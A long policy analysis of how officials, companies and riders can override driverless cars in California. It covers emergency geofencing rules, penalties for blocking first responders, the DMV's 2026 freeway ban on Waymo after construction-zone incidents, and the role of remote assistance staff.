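Some driverless cars have controls that let a person aboard move the car. In an emergency, the companies that run these cars must give police and firefighters access to the controls, so that responders can immobilize the car or drive it out of the way. The companies must also train responders to use the controls. With that training, the officer at Redwood City might have needed much less than half an hour.

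The rider has no right to override the car, even when sitting within reach of the steering wheel, and the DMV's definition of a passenger excludes anyone with a role in operating it. This seems sensible when the rider is drunk or too young to drive. It is harder to defend when the rider is a competent driver, a fire is approaching and the nearest firefighter is three streets away, though an employee on the voice link might be able to help.

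Trucks weighing 10,001 pounds or more do not need the voice device or the access to in-cab controls. Their companies must still answer the telephone and act on messages closing an area. The exemption became more important in April 2026, when the DMV's new regulations opened the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks. Section 38751 allows the DMV, in consultation with the Highway Patrol, to write separate rules for dealing with these trucks. Without such rules, firefighters would have fewer guaranteed ways to move heavy trucks than lighter vehicles, even though the trucks are harder to push.

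### Closing an area

An emergency geofencing message applies to a company's whole fleet, whereas the telephone line and the voice device deal with particular cars. An official identifies the area by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means, and sends the message to the company by "commonly available communication methods", which seem to include email. The message must state how long the closure will last, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official may extend the closure if necessary. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

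An agency may not be able to start sending these messages on the night of a fire. An official must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information. A city that hasn't set this up in advance can still use the telephone line.

The law gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid an area. A car stuck behind two fire engines may take another quarter of an hour to get out, and the company will still have met its deadline. Accounts of the law often blur this distinction. Inside Global Tech's summary, for example, is that a company must direct its fleet to "leave and avoid the area within two minutes", which a reader could easily take to mean that the cars must be gone by then.

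Section 38751 requires the company to give its cars a direction, but the California DMV's announcement describes a stricter duty to keep the area clear. According to the announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), any driverless car inside the zone "must exit", no others may enter, and the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit for a violation. A company worried about its permit has a reason to follow the stricter version, and might turn its cars back several streets early. Its riders would then lose service on more streets than the official had asked to clear.

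The announcement resembles an earlier draft of the regulations. The California DMV (2025) had proposed banning driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed travel to resume. Commenters objected that this was inconsistent with the statute and went beyond it, and the DMV agreed. Under the final definition, the company's direction applies for the period the official specifies, including any extension. This was better for riders, because under the draft a street could have stayed closed to driverless cars simply because the agency forgot to reopen it. The draft was also awkward for cars already inside the area, since they would have to operate in order to leave.

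The statute gives the DMV less power to enforce the rules on geofencing messages than those on the telephone line. Before the DMV renews or expands a permit, the company has to certify that it complies with the rules on the line, the voice device and the in-car controls. The certification doesn't cover geofencing messages, so if a company ignored them, the DMV would have to rely on its other powers over permits. Under the new regulations, these include limiting where, how fast and in what weather the company's cars may drive.

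### A rider who lives inside the area

Suppose a fire breaks out in an apartment building at 6:00 p.m., and at 6:04 a dispatcher sends a robotaxi company a message closing the area within three blocks for 90 minutes. The company has until 6:06 to direct its fleet, and the closure ends at 7:34.

A woman who lives two doors from the fire is riding home in one of the company's cars. Once the company has given its direction, the car can't take her there, and section 38751 has no rule about what the car should do instead. It could let her out three blocks from home, wait at the edge of the area, take her back to where she started or ask her for another destination. Three blocks is a short walk for most people, but not for someone who uses a wheelchair or has a toddler and shopping to carry.

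This section doesn't require the company to tell her that an official has closed the area. She may see a new drop-off point in the app and assume it's a fault. She has no procedure for requesting an exception, even if her children are home alone. A human taxi driver would probably have taken her to the police tape, where she could have explained to an officer that she lived there. The robotaxi may turn back before she sees the tape or an officer.

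Her neighbor is already inside the area at 6:06, a minute from his front door, when the direction reaches his car. Section 38751 doesn't require the car to let him out before it leaves. If it turns round with him aboard, an order to clear the area has become an order to take a passenger somewhere he didn't choose. (He may be grateful for this if the fire is spreading towards his house.)

Firefighters put out the fire by 6:40. The section lets an official extend a closure but has no procedure for ending one early. The company's cars might therefore stay away for another 54 minutes, while human taxi drivers return as soon as the police reopen the street. Presumably the dispatcher could call the company and lift the closure, but she might be dealing with another fire by then.

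Evacuations are the hardest case because a resident without a car may need a robotaxi to get out, and a message that keeps the whole fleet away also keeps away the one she ordered. An official could choose a smaller area or delay the message until people have left. The official might also phone the company and direct particular cars to the residents who need them, but the section has no procedure for combining this with a closure, so someone would have to work it out during the emergency.

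Most of this is defensible. Emergency officials need to close an area quickly, and a dispatcher who first had to consider every rider would send the message too late. Most riders would lose a few minutes, while a car that drives over a fire hose could do much more harm. But this doesn't justify leaving the rider without an explanation. The company could automatically display "emergency officials have closed this area" when it receives the message, which would take none of the dispatcher's time.

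Section 38751 doesn't require anyone to log the messages or review them afterwards. The May 2024 version of the bill would have made some overrides visible from the street. Each car would have needed a device that could signal, from at least 100 feet away and without using the hazard lights, that the car was following an official's direction. The device would also have shown when a remote employee was involved, or when the car's automated system was off and the car would stay where it was. The final section leaves out this requirement. The device would have helped firefighters and other drivers more than passengers, who might have had to get out of the car to see it.

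The 2026 regulations let the DMV request information from a company about an incident, and they require data on immobilized vehicles. A company should be able to tell the DMV when it received a message and what its cars did next, but it may not know why the official sent the message or why it covered an area twenty blocks wide instead of two.

### Who counts as an official, and what counts as an emergency

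The section defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to prevent or limit loss or damage to life, health, property or essential public services. A gas leak or a shooting plainly qualifies. A dignitary's convoy, a concern raised in The Conversation, usually wouldn't, because police plan such visits in advance.

Protests are harder to classify. A march that its organizers announced weeks ago isn't unexpected, but a broken shop window is sudden and involves damage to property. An officer could cite the broken window as grounds for closing the whole district, which would keep robotaxis from bringing in journalists, residents and more protesters. The section requires the stated duration to follow from a reasonable assessment of the emergency, but it has no similar test for the size of the area and sets no maximum for either. The company has two minutes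 to act and no procedure for objecting, so, oddly, it has less opportunity to question an order that closes a district than a request to stop one car.

The list of emergency response officials is open-ended. It includes peace officers, whereas the May 2024 version listed traffic control officers instead, and peace officers include many kinds of state and local officers besides city police. Libicki's concern about how many people have access to a remote stop therefore applies here too, although an official who wants to stop a particular car from a distance must first reach a company employee.

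The loose definition makes that employee's job harder. He has 30 seconds to pick up and must then decide whether the caller is an official, but section 38751 has no procedure for checking. A company could build a check into geofencing messages, perhaps by giving each agency a code along with the information needed to send them. A man in a reflective vest who uses the voice device beside a car is harder to verify, though the employee may be able to see him on the car's cameras and call the local police.

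### Notices and penalties

Because a driverless car has no driver to ticket, Assembly Bill 1777 created the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. A peace officer may issue one to a company after observing an alleged traffic violation by a car that was driving itself, according to the bill's digest on Plural Policy. The DMV also receives the notice. The company must send the DMV the relevant vehicle data and an explanation within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the case for priority review, according to The Robot Report.

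An officer issues a notice after the car has acted, so the notice can't override what the car did. But it gives companies another reason to make their cars obey officers in the road, since a company could presumably receive a notice if its car ignored an officer's raised hand. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, told CBS News that this was the only way to force a company to do better. Cortese thought the new rules might not dramatically change how companies such as Waymo operate in the short term.

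A company must explain within three days why its car crossed a solid line, but section 38751 doesn't require officials to explain why they closed a neighborhood.

In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor, a member of the city's legislature, called for fining companies whose driverless cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The state soon set its own penalty in Senate Bill 1246, which Cortese wrote. The Assembly approved the bill by 65 votes to 11 and the Senate by 28 to 7, and the governor signed it on 30 September.

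Moon (2026), in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, described it a few days later as a penalty for cars that block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Under the full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the penalty doesn't take effect until 1 July 2028. A city attorney or county counsel has to sue, and a court then decides whether to impose it. The maximum is $10,000 per vehicle, which goes to the city or county that sued. The court has to consider how serious the obstruction was and whether it was an isolated case. It may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control, which would probably be the company's first argument after a blackout.

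The 30 minutes start when an official asks the company for a local incident technician, a person who comes to the car and can drive it away or have it towed, not when the car begins to block the road. If a robotaxi blocks a fire station for 20 minutes before the captain gives up on the remote staff and asks for a technician, the company risks this penalty only after the car has been there for 50 minutes. The car near Redwood City, which an officer moved after about half an hour, might not have cost its company anything. A company that doesn't send a technician immediately risks a separate penalty of up to $5,000, and the DMV has to adopt guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive.

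Senate Bill 1246 also addresses some problems the blackout exposed. In a fleetwide failure, a company will have to tell local authorities immediately where the affected cars are and what state they are in. The final text does not limit how many cars one remote employee can monitor, although CBS News reported in the spring that the bill would. It does require enough staff to respond immediately to every call, with an exception for wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control, which could well accompany a blackout.

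For commercial cars without manual controls, remote staff will need to be able to put the car in neutral so that an official can push it, to make it move as the official directs, or to turn it off and keep it stationary until an official directs otherwise. In the last case, the official can decide both when the car stops and when it moves again, regardless of what the company or rider prefers. For the rules on technicians and cars without controls, the new law adds traffic and parking enforcement staff to the list of officials, but it doesn't expressly let them send geofencing messages.

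A company that receives a geofencing message will have to acknowledge it to the official within two minutes. Companies will also have to keep records of how they responded to officials' requests, emergencies and immobilized cars, and send them to the DMV every quarter. The DMV will publish summary statistics for each company. The law doesn't require the records to include the official's reasons for a request, and it still doesn't require anyone to tell the rider.

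## A regulator takes a whole fleet off the freeway

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It restricted two of Waymo's permits, one for commercial service and one for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo had to make its cars comply, since the DMV didn't send commands to them. A rider could still ask for the airport, but the car would have to get there on ordinary streets.

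### The first pause, in May

Waymo had been offering freeway rides for only a year. It started in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, then added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo's cars near Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving, according to a federal filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

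Waymo issued a recall in June, in the form of a software update. It affected 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026), the federal car-safety regulator. Waymo describes two possible causes of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause suggests that a car could detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid a hazard the software rated as worse.

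The company began updating the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Holt (2026) reported the return to freeways on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) lists Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as the places where rides resumed.

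The DMV later said that the November incidents happened despite "a prior restriction", in CBS News's paraphrase. Waymo probably imposed that restriction on itself, at least at first. The California State Assembly's background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), dated 8 June, reports only two DMV actions against driverless-car companies up to then, neither against Waymo.

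### Burlingame and Interstate 280

The software update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The next day, Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, deliberately slowing or holding back the traffic behind them, when a Waymo tried to pass them. A widely circulated video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to force it to slow down.

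A traffic break is an order to every driver behind the patrol cars, and the Waymo didn't follow it. The officer had to rely on the car's programming to brake for an obstacle, much as the officers who stopped the Tesla in 2018 had done. Waymo's remote staff might not have been able to help in time. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that communication delays become a serious problem at 70 miles per hour. A car at that speed covers about 31 metres a second, so it would travel about 15 metres during a half-second delay.

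The DMV announced the ban on 17 November, six days after it took effect. It said Waymo's cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into construction zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. That is relevant but a weak defence, because a regulator makes a hazard finding so that it can act before somebody is hurt.

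Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Its cars had been able to use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November the company filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, says that the filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, two days before the DMV acted.

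The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, by AutoSpies's account, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at an intersection, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer for a moment. With nothing apparently in its way, the Waymo set off again and collided with another vehicle. A human driver would normally assume that the order to stop still applied. The car apparently followed it only for as long as it could see the person who had given it. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, the same day as the traffic break on Interstate 280. (The fix was for intersections, so it may have had no bearing on a line of moving patrol cars.)

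The ban was still in force in late November. Hawkins told KJZZ on 23 November that Waymo had already sent its fleet an update for the problems behind the ban, and that its cars might return sooner than expected. But the company had completed only the update for hand signals, while most of the DMV's case concerned closed lanes. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* described freeway rides as on hold while Waymo worked on the software. The DMV has given no date for the cars' return.

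### The power the DMV used

Until April 2026, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. The Assembly's paper describes how awkward this was. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, froze at intersections, blocked emergency responders and were involved in a collision with a fire truck. The DMV didn't want to shut the service down, so it arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had paused the video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. It never regained permission to drive without a human.

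Under regulations adopted in April 2026, the California DMV can take less drastic measures. It can limit a fleet's size, its hours, or the places, types of road and weather in which it may drive. It can also require a human test driver or support staff in the car. Because the ban covered only one type of road, Waymo could keep its service on ordinary streets, where it says it provides over half a million trips a week.

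The DMV must normally give a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit. One general ground for a restriction is an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, a term the regulations don't define, according to Inside Global Tech. If the DMV determines there is an "imminent hazard", it can act immediately. The paragraph on immediate restrictions to commercial permits mentions only the hazards of testing, but this probably doesn't matter, since another section allows the same step when commercial service poses the hazard.

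To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing how it has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the provision sets no deadline for deciding. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". The last item is broad enough for the DMV to keep the ban in place after Waymo has solved the problem with closed lanes. Waymo can still collect evidence during the ban because it is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

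Waymo may also make a written request for a hearing, which the DMV's director conducts or assigns to someone on the department's staff. The request doesn't suspend the order. The hearing covers only whether the regulations' grounds for action apply, and those grounds don't include how much longer riders' journeys have become. In its public statements, Waymo mentions working with the DMV to resume service but doesn't mention a hearing.

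Under the regulations, the DMV may also take the more severe step of immediately suspending a company's permit for any vehicles subject to an open federal recall of their driving software. The recall for closed lanes covers Waymo's whole driverless fleet, so on paper the DMV could have stopped every Waymo in California until the company finished the remedy. That would have been hard to justify when a freeway ban already kept the cars away from those lanes.

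### A raised hand and a permit condition

An officer directing traffic stops one car for a minute or so, and the rider can see who did it. The DMV's order applied to every driverless Waymo in California at once, for an indefinite period. The DMV didn't know who was riding in the cars and didn't need to locate or suspect anybody, so the power is hard to abuse against a particular person. A police chief who wanted to keep one activist off the freeway could do it with a remote stop, but a permit condition would be useless for that because it applies to the whole fleet.

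The DMV also gave its reasons in public, so reporters could compare them with the video and with Waymo's filings. Nobody could have checked a detective's phone call to a remote assistant this way. But the ban was in force for six days without a public announcement, so a rider whose car avoided Route 101 during that time had no official explanation to look up.

When the DMV restricts a company's permit, the regulations require the company to tell the owners of the affected vehicles about the restriction and the reason for it, but not to tell riders. This makes sense for cars that private buyers own. But according to Waymo's June recall report, Waymo owned all the vehicles potentially affected by the recall. If it also owns all the cars under the ban, the rule doesn't require it to notify anyone outside the company.

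The company also carries out the order. The DMV has no direct link to the cars, so it relies on Waymo to change their routes, and Waymo could lose its permit if it doesn't. This is safer than letting the regulator control the cars itself, because a hacker who broke into the DMV's computers could not take over the fleet. The company can also do more than the order requires, as Waymo did outside California.

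Waymo riders in Phoenix lost freeway trips in the same week as riders in Los Angeles, but no Arizona official had ordered the change. Waymo called its wider pause temporary and said it would evaluate the cars' performance. It can end the pause whenever it likes, without having to show anyone in Arizona that the cars are ready. Only the riders in Los Angeles had a public authority to complain to about the change.

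### State, city or Congress

*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transport officials called for greater local control in November 2026, after the freeway ban and an incident at one of the city's trolley stations. The ban does not cover trolley stations. California's regulations give cities no vote on where driverless cars operate, but before deployment a company must send local authorities a written notice listing the roads, the start date, the hours and a contact person.

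San Francisco's transportation authority had made a more detailed case in January 2023, when it asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request for citywide commercial service. According to the Assembly's paper, the authority described cars that blocked traffic for minutes to hours. It argued that the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, because many happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a stalled car. Many of the cases were on streets with bus lines or bicycle routes, or on the 12 per cent of streets where more than 68 per cent of severe and fatal injury crashes occurred.

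A city learns of such problems before a state agency does. According to the same paper, the DMV learned of stalled cars only from social media and news reports until the new regulations made companies report them. When Waymo's cars stopped all over San Francisco in the December 2025 blackout, the mayor had no authority over the fleet and had to contact the company's chief executive personally to demand that he remove them.

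The state says it already has the authority it needs. Governor Gavin Newsom argued this in 2023 when he vetoed a bill against driverless trucks. According to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, he noted that the legislature had put the DMV in charge of the industry in 2012, to work with state law enforcement agencies. That establishes the state's authority to regulate without showing that cities shouldn't regulate too.

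The practical case for uniform rules is stronger. Route 101 passes through many cities, and a ban that stopped at the Burlingame city limits would have sent cars off the freeway at one exit and back on at the next. Few cities could employ engineers who can judge whether a software update works. California has nearly 500 cities, and a company that had to satisfy all of them might serve only a few. A city council might also use a safety power to protect local taxi drivers, or to please residents who simply dislike the cars.

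These arguments are convincing for freeways and software, but much less convincing for the street beside a trolley station. Cities already close streets for parades and repairs, and the DMV requires companies to certify that their cars are designed to comply with local traffic ordinances. A car that can follow a city's rule for all traffic could presumably follow one for driverless cars alone. The state could reasonably decide whether the software is fit for a type of road, and a city could reasonably keep the cars off particular streets if it gives public reasons that somebody outside the city can review.

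EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new state regulations in Texas would require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, after robotaxis had blocked first responders. A state can restrict or withdraw a licence, as California can with its permits. A 2017 state law still bars Texas cities from regulating driverless cars, so an Austin official who wants the cars kept away from a fire station has to persuade the company or the state.

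Congress could take much of this power away from the states as well. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. States would have kept their usual powers over registration, licensing and traffic law. The Senate did not pass the bill.

New federal standards could displace some state rules even without such a bill. Under existing law, once a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state's standard for that aspect must be identical. NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Tsipursky's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). Earlier that month, the agency had warned of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first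 responders.

The freeway ban would be a difficult case under a federal standard for work zones. Where a fleet may drive looks like a matter of road use, which states have always controlled. But the DMV will lift the ban only when the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, which looks like a test of performance. Waymo could argue that a car meeting the federal standard had already passed that test. California could answer that it was judging how one company's cars had behaved on its roads, not setting a standard for every car. The outcome might depend on how NHTSA words the standard.

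### The rider who did nothing wrong

A fleet-wide order can seem like the least intrusive override. It doesn't stop anyone, lock any doors or collect personal information. Riders still reach the destinations they chose. The DMV banned Waymo's cars from the freeway, but riders can take it in a car with a human driver.

This is mostly right for any single rider, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could significantly change the routes, the length of rides and the cost compared with Uber or Lyft. *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds that trips to the airport or between distant parts of a city may take much longer. Some of these riders can easily switch to another service, but that may not be easy for a blind rider whose guide dog human drivers have turned away.

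The small losses also add up. Suppose one in fifty of Waymo's half a million weekly trips would have used a freeway, and each now takes ten minutes longer. Together, riders would lose about 1,700 hours a week. The true share could be much higher or lower, and the trips are spread over several states, but an officer who wrongly stopped one car for twenty minutes every day would take years to cause that much delay. A mistaken order to a whole fleet could therefore do more total harm than many mistaken stops, even though no single rider would have much to complain about.

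The ban may also make some riders less safe if they switch to human drivers. Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that Tsipursky cites. That is a serious argument against banning the cars in general, but it is weaker here because an average over many kinds of driving doesn't show how a car behaves in a closed freeway lane, and because the people most at risk there are construction workers, who never agreed to take part in a trial.

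The DMV could have issued a narrower order that closed only certain freeways, restricted the hours, or required a trained person in every car on a freeway. Closing only Route 101 would have missed Interstate 280, and restricting the hours would have worked only if the incidents happened at predictable times. A person in the car would have let riders keep their routes while protecting the workers better, though Waymo might have dropped most freeway trips rather than pay for the staff. A voluntary pause, a recall and a software update had failed to keep the cars out of closed lanes, so the DMV had good reason to choose the order that was easiest to check.

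The ban inconveniences the rider because of a fault in Waymo's software, but it doesn't punish him, just as closing an unsafe bridge doesn't punish the people who drive across it. Those drivers would learn from a sign that the bridge is closed and who closed it, and the rider can fairly ask for the same information about the freeway. Waymo could put it in the app, as it could for an area closed in an emergency, but here it could do so before he accepts the fare, when he can still choose another car.

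## What the rider can order and what the company can overrule

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo towards their home in San Francisco's Mission District. On Route 101 the car reached a construction zone and tried to merge into another lane. It then accelerated down the construction lane for roughly 20 seconds, according to CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. Slade put its speed at 70 miles per hour. Johns (2026) reports in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* that the car drove through the cones, a highway patrol car gave chase, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually took an exit and pulled over in a residential neighborhood.

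The couple and the police wanted the car to stop, and Waymo presumably did not want it driving between construction trucks at that speed. Nobody had overridden the couple, but the software kept driving, and neither they, the police nor Waymo managed to interrupt it.

In principle, the couple could try to stop the car by pressing the "Pull over" button or calling Waymo's support staff. Slade told CBS News that "no one was picking up", so they seem to have tried calling. Neither interview mentions the button. It might not have helped, because the car would have had to find a safe place to stop and there may not have been one among the trucks. Slade said they couldn't climb into the driver's seat or even open the door, which would have been dangerous at 70 miles per hour anyway.

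The company's role is less clear. In the CBS News interview, the couple said they heard from a Waymo employee only after the car had pulled over, when she asked what they wanted to do next and whether they wanted to continue the journey. But Charles's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police* reproduces Slade's posts from the time, which describe "a remote operator or something" telling them to keep their seat belts on just before the car entered the construction zone. Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* says a remote operator "reportedly intervened", but Slade's own wording is vaguer, and he may have heard a recording. If it was a person, Waymo had someone on the line at that point who either couldn't stop the car or didn't.

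Waymo's later recall filing with NHTSA suggests that its staff couldn't do much, because the remedy included changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. The remedy also included a better response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo offered Slade three free rides worth up to $40 each.

### The rider's commands

A Waymo rider unlocks the car from the app and presses Start ride. During the trip, the rider can change the destination, have the car pull over or cancel, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. The rider can also open the windows, move the seat, choose the music and call Support. All other controls are off-limits, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. The software chooses the route and, when the rider asks to pull over, where to stop.

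Waymo's terms of service (2023) forbid riders to use the Pull over button unless they need to get out before their destination. Cruise's *Ridehail Terms* put the same limit on that company's button for ending a ride early. Read strictly, the rule bars a nervous rider from stopping the car for a minute to find out whether something is wrong. Waymo would be foolish to enforce it against somebody in Slade's position. But the rule has a purpose, because a fleet of cars that stopped whenever a passenger wanted to pause would block many bus lanes.

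Riders may not touch the steering wheel or pedals. If they do, the car is meant to stop safely and alert Support, according to InsideEVs' *'Resisting The Urge'*.

Waymo keeps much wider powers for itself. Under the 2023 terms, it can change or suspend its service areas "in our sole discretion", and it can end a person's right to use the service without notice. It used the first power on a passenger named Schwartz, whose car halted during a trip. An employee told Schwartz to request another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". Business Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026) reports that, according to a company spokesperson, Waymo had restricted the area after its operations team learned of a planned protest. The spokesperson didn't respond when asked which protest.

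Waymo overrode the rider here, apparently without a request from any official. A California dispatcher can close the same streets only in an emergency and must state how long the closure will last, but Waymo faces neither requirement. It may have had a good reason, since crowds have attacked robotaxis before and a car could get stuck in a march. Still, Schwartz learned of the restriction only when the car stopped, and a company that knows about a protest in advance can warn a rider before the trip begins. Waymo gave Schwartz a refund and promised to look into how it could have served the rider better.

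Permanent changes get more scrutiny inside the company. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) describes a Waymo Safety Board that must approve software updates and changes to the service territory. Its members are the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the co-chief executives. But riders have no part in that process, and the 2023 terms send many disputes to individual arbitration, so riders with the same complaint can't easily pursue it together.

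### When the car asks a person for help

When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, for instance at a lane half closed by cones, it can ask a remote assistant for help. This employee looks at the camera views and sensor data, then answers a question about the scene or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path. Waymo (2024) says the car evaluates the answer and remains in control of the driving. It may follow the advice, or stop if it judges stopping to be safer. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the system, adds that the car can also ask for clarification or refuse the guidance, and compares the assistants to air traffic controllers. If the car remains stuck, Waymo may send a roadside worker to retrieve it.

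Waymo's head of global operations wrote to the Senate that the assistants advise only when the car requests help, according to TechYes' *Waymo remote assistance senate letter robotaxi philippines* (2026). This way, 70 employees don't have to watch thousands of cars, but the system works best when the car detects that it needs help. If the car hasn't recognised a construction zone, as may have happened in May, nothing prompts it to send a request. On Route 101, the riders were best placed to notice the mistake.

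Few people outside the industry knew about these employees before a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. In his written testimony, Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, described nearly 200 million miles driven "entirely without a human behind the wheel" but didn't mention remote staff. When Senator Edward Markey questioned him, Peña revealed that some of these workers were overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) gives their job title as "fleet response agents".

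Waymo disclosed that month that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, and that about half of the agents worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the company's Event Response Team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. That exception fits poorly with the title of Waymo's own account, *Advice, Not Control* (2026). The account gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for the American centers and 250 for those abroad.

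Much of the public argument was about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Markey objected to the longer delay and to Waymo requiring its overseas staff to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The licence matters if an assistant has to know an American traffic rule. The extra tenth of a second seems less important for advice to a car that is already stopped, although it would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely.

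*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies Markey wrote to refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff help with rare problems or take part in most trips. The companies' arrangements also differ widely. Tesla told Markey that its staff may take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

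All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a proposed path through a wall it can see, but it is much less able to reject the answer to a question it asked because it couldn't see or interpret something. Better training won't remove that weakness. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, a critic of the industry, discusses a reported Waymo mishap in which a remote assistant supplied the color of a traffic light. He argues that a person who does this is performing part of the driving, even if the car remains "in charge".

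Waymo's *Independent Audits* (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD spent several days at Waymo's operation and confirmed that its policies and practices matched an industry standard for remote assistance. That offers some reassurance, but an audit of training and procedures doesn't show how often the assistants make mistakes or how often the cars catch them.

A company sometimes seems unable to control its own car. In 2021, a Waymo in Chandler, Arizona, received what the company called "improper" guidance at a line of cones and got stuck. A Waymo employee was telling the passenger, Joel Johnson, that help was coming when the car drove off. "Are we moving?" the employee asked. The car stopped further down the road, then drove away again when a human driver reached it. KESQ's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* (2021) quotes Bryant Walker Smith,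 a law professor, who was surprised that nobody had ordered the car to stay where it was. The technology has changed a great deal since then, but the episode is a reason to check whether a company can always stop its cars.

Whether the person or the car makes the final decision is a design choice, and researchers have tried other arrangements. For *Guiding, not Driving*, Felix Tener and Joel Lanir built a 175-screen prototype for a remote operator's tablet and tested it with 14 people who had experience operating ground vehicles remotely. In its three scenes, police blocked the road, the car had to join heavy traffic, or an obstacle stood in the way. The operator chose a command such as "bypass from left" and the car did the steering. Their rule about shadows and puddles divides authority between the two.

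That division seems better than giving either side the last word on everything, though the evidence for it is modest. The participants worked with animated screenshots, so the study could test whether experts found the commands usable but not whether a real car would carry them out safely. A bar at the top of the tablet always showed whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver was in control. A similar display could have helped Slade, who had to guess whether he had heard from "a remote operator or something".

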